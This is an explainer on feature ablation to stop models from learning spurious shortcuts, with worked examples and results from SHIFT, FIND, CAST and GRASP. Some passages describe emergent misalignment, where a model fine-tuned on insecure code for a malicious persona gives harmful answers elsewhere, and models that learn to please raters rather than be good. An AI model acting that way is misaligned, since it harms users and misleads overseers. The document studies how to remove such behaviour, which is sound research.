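# Ablating interpretable features during training as an alternative to repairing biased or incomplete data

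## How biased or incomplete data mislead a model, and what it means to remove a feature

Ablating features during training is a technique for keeping a machine-learning model from relying on a misleading pattern in its training data. A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and it can use any pattern that improves the fit, even one unrelated to the task. The usual remedy is to change the examples. With ablation, researchers leave the examples unchanged and block the part of the model's internal representation that carries the misleading pattern, so that training can only use what remains. The technique comes from interpretability research, which studies what the quantities inside a neural network represent.

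### Shortcut learning

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a deliberately biased training set for telling professors from nurses. They started from Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labeled by profession and gender, and kept only the male professors and female nurses, so each person's profession also identified their gender. They ran these biographies through Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged its internal activations over the words of each biography, and fitted a linear classifier to the averages. When they tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. On the group it handled worst, its accuracy was 24.4%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

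Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on data resembling the training set but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training pictures, because the network could tell stars from moons by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training data makes shape a better rule than the other two, and an ordinary held-out test cannot expose the problem because its pictures share the same arrangement.

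A more formal definition appears in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). Split the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part tells something about the label $y$ during training that the core part does not, and tells nothing extra once the model is in use:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}.$$

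This definition is slightly too narrow for the professors and nurses. If the words about a person's work already determine the profession, gender adds no information even in training, yet the classifier uses it. It is more useful here to call a feature spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. A model also may not learn every correlation in its data. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with a label from the subset that the trained classifier uses, and only that subset gives any reason to intervene.

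Language models pick up shortcuts in the same way. In one experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative one did, and the model learned to predict positive sentiment from mentions of ambiance. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment the same way. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Every example in the insecure-code data came from a prompt asking for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer, so the coding task and the malicious persona always occur together and fine-tuning teaches both.

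### A false correlation and a gap are different faults

The professor and nurse data contain a correlation that should not be there. Data can also have a coverage gap, where a group, case or behaviour appears too rarely for the model to learn what it needs. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the distinction in probabilities. Let $a$ be an attribute such as gender or image background, and let $x_{\text{core}}$ be the content that determines the label $y$. A spurious correlation means that $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is much larger than $p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ in training, though the two are equal at test time. In the most extreme coverage gap, $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ is zero in training for attributes that appear later.

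The distinction matters because remedies for one fault tend not to work on the other. Yang and colleagues tested 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms consistently improved results for the group the model handled worst when the main fault was a spurious correlation. The gains were small when some attributes were rare in the training data, and results were slightly worse than with ordinary training when some attributes were absent from it.

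Real datasets often have several faults at once. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, and the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 images. The professor and nurse data contain no male nurses, so by head count they are incomplete. How much this matters depends on whether the rest of the data contains the words needed to recognize male nurses. The biographies of female nurses are full of words about nursing, and if male nurses use the same words, the classifier can learn them from the women's biographies, and gender only interferes. But if male nurses mostly worked in a specialty whose vocabulary never occurs in the training biographies, removing gender would leave the classifier with no useful information for recognizing them.

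A shortage of examples does not always do much damage, either. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed varying shares of a disadvantaged group from seven training sets, in some runs the whole group, and kept the test sets intact. Under-representation led to less discrimination than the fairness literature usually assumes. Labels tilted against the group did more harm, especially when other columns in the data gave away who belonged to it. (Wrong labels are a separate fault, and removing a feature does not correct them.)

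### Why the data cannot always be repaired

Data repair means changing the training set by rebalancing or reweighting groups, deleting or rewording examples, or adding new ones. Breaking a spurious correlation this way requires disambiguating data, in this case labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Deleting the gender column instead is not enough because, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, names and many other details also encode gender, so a model can still infer it.

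Chest X-rays provide one case where repairing the data works and another where it cannot. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on scans from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of scans and the other in 1.2%. Networks could identify a scan's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC (the chance that a random sick patient ranks above a random healthy one) of 0.861. The trained network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. Because both original systems had sick and healthy patients, the researchers could subsample the scans until pneumonia was equally common in each. A network trained on this balanced set performed consistently at the third system.

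That option did not exist for the early COVID-19 detectors. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of dataset that several published systems had used, with 408 positive X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, even the style of the letter marking left or right, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Networks trained on these images lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Neither source supplies both positive and negative scans, so there is no group to reweight, and collecting more images from the same two sources would not help.

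Repair also fails when nobody has noticed the problem. Reweighting requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that in many real datasets the groups have no labels and nobody knows how they formed. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it. The repair looked easy afterwards, because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the same insecure code came with an educational framing. But a person has to suspect the framing before thinking of changing it. Marks and colleagues describe a harder case for language models trained on human ratings. If pleasing the rater and actually being good earn an answer the same reward on every available example, no relabelling of those examples will separate the two.

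### Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of $d$ numbers, called activations, which form a vector $x$ in $d$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in that space. If $v$ is a vector of length one pointing in the direction for "female", the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends in that direction. The individual coordinates of $x$, called neurons, rarely match a single property that people can interpret, so researchers have to search for the directions that do.

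A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form. An encoder computes how strongly each entry is present, $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths. Marks and colleagues write the result as

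$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the dictionary does not capture. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, $\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$, where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed vector. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero on any given input. The dictionaries for Pythia-70M had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

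The resulting latents are often interpretable. In the biography classifier, one latent was active on female-related words in biographies of women and raised the probability of words like "husband" and "née". Another was active on "RN" and "nurse". Human raters scored the latents most important to that classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, and the corresponding neurons at 36.0. The gap is large, though the raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and outsiders might have scored both differently.

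Researchers disagree about how much these dictionaries recover. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from known features so they could check the results. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the true features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random directions or activation patterns did about as well as trained ones on the standard tests (for example, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability). A readable label on a latent is therefore weak evidence that the latent captures a whole concept. For removing gender from a classifier, the more relevant check is whether the classifier stops depending on gender once the latent is removed.

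### Three ways to ablate

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to the activations and lets the rest of the model run on the altered vector $x'$. Zero ablation switches a latent off:

$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,v_i.$$

Mean ablation fixes the latent at its average strength $\bar{f}_i$ over some dataset, so that it no longer varies from one input to the next:

$$x' = x - \big(f_i(x) - \bar{f}_i\big)\,v_i.$$

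Projection needs only a direction $v$ of length one, from an SAE or from anywhere else, and flattens the activations along it:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v.$$

For several directions at once, let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning them; then $x' = x - QQ^\top x$.

A small example shows how the three differ. Suppose two latents have directions $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and are active at strengths 2 and 1, with no constant or error term. The activation is $(2.6, 0.8)$. Zero ablation of the first latent gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Mean ablation gives $(1.1, 0.8)$ if that latent's average strength is 0.5. Projecting out $v_1$ gives $(0, 0.8)$, because it also removes the part of the second latent that lies along $v_1$.

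Projection removes everything along $v$, including anything the autoencoder had left in its error term, but it also removes part of the signal from other features that share the direction. Zero ablation is less destructive and suits sparse latents, which are already zero on most inputs. Neurons have no such default value, which is a reason to set them to their means instead. Marks and colleagues did this when they ablated neurons for comparison.

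### A worked example with two features

Suppose the activations have just two coordinates. The profession signal is $x_1$ and gender is $x_2$, and the label $y$ is $+1$ for nurses and $-1$ for professors. In the training data $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 2y$: both signals are perfect, and gender is twice as large. The classifier outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and it fits every training example exactly if

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1.$$

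Infinitely many weights satisfy this. The intended answer $(1, 0)$ does, and so does $(0, \tfrac{1}{2})$, which uses gender alone.

With squared error, each step of gradient descent moves the weights along a combination of the training inputs, as *Direction Matters* (2020) explains. Every input here is a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so weights that start at zero always have the form $c\,(1, 2)$. Fitting the labels requires $c + 4c = 1$, so training finds $w = (1, 2)/5$. This is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, 2018) restates the general result for linear models. Gender is twice as large as the profession signal and also gets twice the weight, so it supplies four-fifths of every output.

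For a male nurse, $(1, -2)$, the output is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, so the classifier calls him a professor. Setting $x_2$ to zero after training leaves 0.2, which has the right sign, but a stray contribution of $-0.3$ from anything else in the input would flip it. The weight on the profession signal is still small because gender supplied most of the output during training. If $x_2$ is zero during training as well, the only way to fit the labels is $w_1 = 1$, and the male nurse gets an output of 1.

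| Procedure | Weights | Female nurse (1, 2) | Male nurse (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Gender zeroed after training | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gender zeroed during training and use | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Biased classifier refitted with gender zeroed, block then lifted | (1, 0.4) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary training with one male nurse added | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

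The fourth row applies to models that are already biased when the ablation starts. While the block is on, no gradient reaches $w_2$, so the old weight of 0.4 stays unchanged and affects the output again once the block is lifted. The last row shows data repair. A single correctly labelled male nurse adds the equation $w_1 - 2w_2 = 1$, which leaves $(1, 0)$ as the only solution. Reweighting the original examples would not have helped, because they all give the same equation.

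The choice of ablation can matter even in this example. If the classes are equally common, the gender feature $x_2$ averages zero, and mean ablation gives the same result as zero ablation. If three-quarters of the examples are nurses, $x_2$ averages 1, and fixing it at 1 after training adds 0.4 to every output. Every professor then scores $-0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2$ and is classified as a nurse. Refitting the classifier with an adjustable constant term removes the offset.

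Marks and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) to the real biography classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0% after ablation, and to 89.0% after they refit the classifier on the same flawed data. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), a method for language models, keeps the block in place throughout fine-tuning.

The example depends on the two signals agreeing perfectly, which is the extreme case of a tendency that also appears in messier data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets where the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right less often but was larger in the input. Linear models were relatively unbiased, since the examples where the features disagree constrain the weights. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden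 layer relied on the larger feature more than an optimal classifier would, and could prefer it to the more reliable one if the size difference was large enough. The accompanying proof that linear networks lack this bias assumes very little spread within each class. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop that assumption and find that a linear network also learns a feature sooner and gives it more weight when that feature dominates more of the training examples.

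Ablation cannot fill a coverage gap, as the same arithmetic shows. Suppose the training data never contain the profession signal, so $x_1 = 0$ in every example, and keep $x_2 = 2y$. Ordinary training gives $w = (0, \tfrac{1}{2})$, a classifier that uses only gender. With gender zeroed, every training input is $(0, 0)$, so the gradient is zero and the weights stay at zero. The classifier no longer discriminates by gender, but it outputs 0 for everyone.

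## Choosing which features to remove

In the two-coordinate example, gender was the second coordinate, but in a real model someone has to find it. Marks and colleagues trained 19 dictionaries on Pythia-70M, one for the word embeddings and three for each of its six layers. These contain more than 600,000 latents in total, too many for a person to read. SHIFT therefore starts by calculating which latents have the largest effect on the classifier's output. A person then reads only those and decides which are irrelevant to the task.

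### Ranking features by their effect

Choosing the latents whose activity best matches the unwanted attribute can fail, because the classifier may not use those latents. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that for a broad class of models, such a match generally does not determine what an intervention will do. They also tested four pairings of a model with a sparse autoencoder. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, a linear probe fitted to the latents' activity correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than chance. An estimate based on gradients was correct in 91–97%.

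The quantity to estimate is the indirect effect. Let $m$ be some number computed from the model's output. Marks and colleagues used the classifier's loss on the correct label, $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$, so a higher value is worse. If $a$ is the strength of a latent on input $x$, the effect of ablating it is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x).$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a=0)$ means running the model on the same input with $a$ forced to zero, so everything downstream changes accordingly. A large positive value means the classifier relied on that latent to get the answer right. A more general version replaces $a$ with its value $a'$ on a second input. For example, comparing "The teacher" with "The teachers" finds the latents that carry grammatical number.

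Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every latent. The first-order estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in activation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

Zero ablation sets $a' = 0$, so the estimate is $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the latents.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$, and it can be badly wrong when the loss doesn't. Suppose a latent of strength 1 adds 4 to the classifier's log-odds for the correct answer, and nothing else contributes. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-4}) = 0.018$ with the latent and $\log 2 = 0.693$ without it, so the true effect of removing it is 0.675. The first-order estimate is only 0.072, because the classifier is already confident and the loss is nearly flat at the latent's current value.

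Integrated gradients fix most of this by averaging the gradient at $N$ points along the way:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{ig}} = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + \frac{k}{N}(a - a')}.$$

With $N = 10$ the example gives 0.774, which is somewhat high but about the right size. Marks and colleagues found the faster estimate accurate for most latents, but too low in the first layer's MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer) and in the early layers of the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. They used integrated gradients with ten points instead. This takes more computation as the number of points grows. It also takes more in deeper networks, because latents that feed into one another need separate passes. The method is practical for a model with 70 million parameters, but much less so for a large one.

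When choosing which features to remove, the order of their estimated effects matters more than the exact sizes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) compared first-order estimates with exact ablations on 30 hospital discharge notes, using about 180 latents per note. The average error was 38% of the average effect, but the rank correlation was 0.976. The paper measured effects on the log-odds instead of the loss, which avoids the flat region in the example above. In that example, the log-odds fall by exactly 4, which matches the first-order estimate.

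Marks and colleagues scored each latent by summing its effects over the words of each biography, then averaging these sums over biographies. Sixty-seven latents passed their threshold. A lower threshold would catch weaker shortcuts but leave more latents to read.

### Judging relevance

The 67 latents included detectors for female names and pronouns, as well as the latent for nursing words. Both kinds help predict the label in the training data, so ranking latents by effect cannot separate them. Telling them apart requires knowing what the task is about.

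For each latent, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most in the Pile, a large general text collection, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 latents to be irrelevant and kept the other 12. Ranking the latents first probably made this easier, since human raters found the latents that mattered most to this classifier much more interpretable than randomly chosen ones, which averaged 52.8 out of 100. However, the raters tended to describe latents by topic ("text about politics") and to miss grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. This is harmless when the features to remove are pronouns and names, but it could lead people to miss a shortcut based on the form of a text. They would also miss a shortcut in the autoencoder's error term, because the ranking can show that the error term matters but there is no latent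 to interpret.

Mu and Chen use a language model to interpret latents. Their system, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), predicts from a discharge note whether a patient will die within 30 days, and they worry that it will use templates, separators and other documentation habits as shortcuts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the ten passages that activate a latent most. It describes the latent in a sentence or two, assigns it to one of seven categories, and classifies it as related or unrelated to mortality. They run this procedure three times. CAST suppresses a latent only if all three runs label it unrelated to mortality and either a formatting artifact or a de-identification artifact (such as the placeholder that replaces a patient's name).

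Across 12 combinations of model, layer and autoencoder type, all three runs agreed on whether a latent was an artifact for 87.9–93.3% of latents, and on whether it related to mortality for 82.6–87.7%. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.749–0.806 for artifacts and 0.707–0.749 for mortality. Of the latents that at least one run labeled an artifact, only 44–51% were suppressed under the unanimity rule. This protects clinical information but leaves some artifacts in place.

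These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, since three runs of one model with one prompt can agree on the same mistake, and no clinician checked the labels. One latent that pushes predictions toward death is labeled "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease. But its sample passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like the standard warnings on a discharge sheet. If so, the judge kept the kind of boilerplate that CAST is meant to remove.

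CAST also skips the ranking step when it decides what to suppress. It removes every latent that passes the vote, however small its effect, because a weak artifact might matter more under different documentation practices. Mu and Chen suggest using the effect scores to choose the few hundred most influential latents for expert review, which would be a sensible way to catch labels like the one above.

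### An early attempt with crowdworkers

People were switching off learned features before sparse autoencoders became common. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) did this in small convolutional networks, which classify a text by scanning it for short phrases. For each of a network's 30 features, the researchers drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it, and ten crowdworkers said which class the cloud suggested, if any. The researchers disabled the features whose use by the network the majority disagreed with. They then refitted the final layer on the original data.

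The researchers first checked whether people could judge features from word clouds. For a model trained on restaurant reviews, they used workers' ratings to split the 30 features into a top, middle and bottom ten. Disabling the top ten lowered macro F1 (an accuracy score that gives each class equal weight) from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the bottom ten raised it to 0.743. The check failed for a different kind of network, a bidirectional LSTM, where disabling the middle ten hurt more than disabling the top ten. The researchers suspected that their word clouds described those features badly, which would have made the workers' ratings less reliable.

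The bias experiments used two training sets: biographies of surgeons and nurses, and a set called Waseem, which contained abusive and harmless messages. Classifiers trained on Waseem tend to label texts about women as abusive. The researchers instructed workers not to count gendered words as evidence for either class. To measure bias, they calculated how far the error rates on texts mentioning men and texts mentioning women each were from the overall rate, then added the two distances. They did this separately for false positives and false negatives.

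| Training data and rule | Features disabled (of 30) | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd vote | 11.3 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, any gender word | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Waseem, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Waseem, crowd vote | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
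| Waseem, any gender word | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

The crowd's choices reduced bias on the biographies but increased it on Waseem. Bias also rose when the researchers tested the Waseem classifiers on Wikitoxic, a separate set of abusive and harmless comments. Many features in these classifiers responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers reasonably decided that such phrases indicated abuse, so the features stayed. After 12 other features were removed, the refitted final layer probably relied more on these mixed ones.

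The researchers then had one annotator apply a stricter rule and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, whatever else they contained. On Waseem, both gaps fell below their original values, but macro F1 dropped by 4 points. On Wikitoxic, macro F1 dropped by 1 point, and the false-positive gap only returned to about its original level. The rule reduced performance much less on the biographies, perhaps because those of surgeons and nurses contain many words unrelated to gender.

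The crowd's votes worked better when the artifact had its own features. In a task separating posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, many features for atheism responded to the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Disabling about 14 features lowered macro F1 on the original source from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it on unrelated web pages from 0.731 to 0.799.

If a feature mixes two concepts, developers must either keep the bias or lose some of the signal. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues concluded that their method would work better with representations that separate concepts more cleanly. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce such representations, but tests by Korznikov and colleagues give reason to doubt that every latent holds only one concept.

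### Directions from other sources

For projection, one alternative to a dictionary is principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The first is the unit vector

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \sum_i \big(v \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. CAFT has one version that uses latents and another that uses principal components. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues class both as labelled methods, because someone has to identify the unwanted concept first.

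Another option is a labelled mean difference, which is the average activation on examples with the unwanted attribute minus the average on examples without it. This is simple and needs no dictionary, but the resulting direction depends on the examples. In the two-coordinate example, the training data contain only female nurses at $(1, 2)$ and male professors at $(-1, -2)$. Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives $(2, 4)$, a direction that mixes gender with profession. The first principal component points the same way. Projecting out either would set every training input to zero, removing all information about profession.

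Adding equal numbers of male nurses at $(1, -2)$ and female professors at $(-1, 2)$ changes the women's average to $(0, 2)$ and the men's to $(0, -2)$. The difference is then $(0, 4)$, which lies entirely along the gender axis. The added examples need gender labels but not profession labels. However, the training set has no male nurses or female professors, so this method only helps when such examples are available elsewhere.

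Researchers can use a language model to generate contrasting examples instead of collecting them. For one of their baselines, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues sampled answers from the model they had fine-tuned on flawed data. A judge labelled each answer as aligned or misaligned, and the difference between the two groups' average activations gave the direction. This method requires somebody to already know to look for misalignment.

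### Reading the direction from a first fine-tune

Their main method, GRASP, needs no labels. It uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and learns a small low-rank change $\Delta W$ to each. The researchers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, letting it learn the shortcut, and then compute the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$. These are the unit vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ that maximize $u^\top \Delta W v$. Roughly, $v_1$ is the input direction that $\Delta W$ responds to most strongly, and $u_1$ is the direction of the resulting output. The researchers then discard this first fine-tune and use the two vectors to constrain a second one.

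The argument that the strongest direction should be the spurious one treats $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients from $N$ training examples. It splits each gradient into a spurious part and a task part, $g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$, and makes three assumptions.

1. The spurious factor is coherent. Every example pushes the weights in the same way and only the strength varies, so $g_i^S = \alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$ with $\alpha_i > 0$ and average strength $\bar\alpha$.
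2. The task is complex. Its gradient is an average $\mu_T$ plus independent noise of size at most $\tau$, and $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions. Insecure code, for example, includes SQL injection, buffer overflows and hard-coded passwords.
3. The spurious link is surprising to the pretrained model, so that learning it takes large gradients: $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than both $\|\mu_T\|_F$ (the overall size of $\mu_T$) and $\tau/\sqrt{N}$.

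The theorem then bounds how well the singular vectors match the true spurious directions $u_S$ and $v_S$:

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2\|\mu_T\|_F}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

A value of 1 on the left means a perfect match. The proof compares the spurious and task parts of $\Delta W$, each summed over all examples. The spurious part has strength $N\bar\alpha$ in a single direction, while the task part has strength at most $N\|\mu_T\|_F/\sqrt{r_T}$ in any one direction. The top singular value is at least the strength of $\Delta W$ along $u_S$ and $v_S$, and the strength along $u_1$ and $v_1$ can be that large only if they nearly match $u_S$ and $v_S$.

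With a large dataset, the last term disappears. If the spurious part is five times the size of the task part and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least $1 - 2/(5 \times 4) = 0.9$. If the spurious part is only half the size of the task part, the lower bound is zero. The match can never be negative, so the bound then gives no information about what the singular vectors contain.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the theorem does not apply where the link is not surprising. But the calculation still returns a top pair of vectors in that case, and they may well belong to the task. The sizes $\bar\alpha$ and $\|\mu_T\|_F$ are also hard to measure, because the spurious factor and the task appear together in every training example. The researchers can check whether the first singular value stands out. On average, it was 2.3 times the second after fine-tuning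 on bad medical advice and 2.8 times after fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice, and the later values declined smoothly. That fits the theory, but a narrow task with one dominant direction would also produce a gap. The researchers recommend inspecting the vectors before removing anything, so the choice still depends partly on human judgement.

The surprise assumption also fails for some familiar biases. A malicious persona attached to coding questions is probably surprising to a pretrained model, but the link between women and nursing isn't, because it is common in ordinary text. The theorem gives no reason to expect the top singular vector to be the shortcut for stereotypes the model has already learned.

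### Does reading the features bring the missing data back?

SHIFT is appealing because it works without disambiguating data. An obvious objection is that the Pile surely mentions male nurses and female professors. If people recognize a gender latent by reading such passages, then SHIFT still relies indirectly on disambiguating examples.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the reading step uses additional unlabelled text, but point out that it uses no additional labels and no further biographies from the classification dataset, labelled or not. This answers the objection as far as obtaining data is concerned, because general text is readily available and labelled counterexamples may not exist. It leaves open whether the method depends on exposure to such cases.

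For gender it probably does not. Suppose a person could read only the original biographies of male professors and female nurses. A latent that is active on "she", "her" and women's first names would still be easy to recognize. The reader could not rule out that it responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but nobody would take that hypothesis seriously. FIND is some evidence for this view, since its word clouds came entirely from the training data and the crowd's choices still reduced bias on the biographies. (Those biographies did include some male nurses and female surgeons, so the test is not a clean one.)

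The objection applies more strongly to the dictionary itself. Marks and colleagues trained their autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens from the Pile. An autoencoder trained only on the biased biographies might be less likely to learn separate latents for gender and nursing. Training would still favor some separation, because the autoencoder processes one token at a time and "she" and "RN" are different tokens, but features that summarize a whole passage could easily merge.

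Choosing a latent to remove is even harder when the concepts are subtle. For example, a model might be trained to judge whether statements are true using only statements that people can check. One latent might represent truth and another might represent what well-informed people believe. The two would be active together on every passage a reader can verify, so more text of the same kind would not help distinguish them. Choosing the right one to remove would then be about as difficult as labelling the missing examples, the statements people cannot check.

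## Removing gender features from a profession classifier

After judging 55 of the 67 influential latents irrelevant, Marks and colleagues set those 55 to zero and measured the classifier again with its weights unchanged. In SHIFT's optional last step, they refitted the classifier on the same male professors and female nurses, keeping the 55 latents at zero.

Refitting changed only the linear classifier, which reads the language model's second-to-last layer. The researchers tuned training settings for the original classifier and for a comparison classifier trained on balanced data, but not for SHIFT. Tuning SHIFT on balanced biographies would have used data the method is meant to work without.

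### The comparison methods

The oracle, a comparison classifier trained on balanced data, shows what data repair would achieve if the missing biographies were available.

Concept bottleneck probing works from a list of relevant concepts instead of a list of irrelevant ones. The researchers wrote down 20 keywords, such as "triage", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation", and computed the similarity between each biography's activations and those for each keyword. They then trained a classifier on those 20 similarities alone. This method also needs no balanced data, but someone has to know in advance which concepts are relevant to the task.

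Two further comparisons had the unfair advantage of using the balanced set. The "feature skyline" ablated the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender on that set, and the "neuron skyline" did the same with 55 neurons. The researchers also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

### Results

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

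| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors and female nurses | Male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
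| SHIFT, then refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Oracle (balanced data) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as a guess of male and "nurse" as a guess of female. A perfect profession classifier would score 50%, because half the people in the balanced set have the profession associated with the other gender in the training data.

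The calculation behind the last two columns is short. For a male professor or a female nurse, the output is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. For a male nurse or a female professor, it is right about exactly one. If $P$ is profession accuracy, $G$ is gender accuracy and the four groups are the same size, then

$$\text{accuracy on matching groups} = P + G - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{accuracy on reversed groups} = P - G + \tfrac12.$$

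The matching groups are the two in the training data, and the reversed groups are the two it lacks.

The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of examples in the matching groups and 24.5% in the reversed groups. Its accuracy on its worst group was 24.4%, so it must have done about equally badly on male nurses and female professors. Ablation raised accuracy on the reversed groups to 84.5% and lowered it on the matching groups to 92.5%. The oracle scores 92.4% on the matching groups, so the drop doesn't indicate damage to the classifier; the original's extra accuracy came from using gender where it happened to give the right answer.

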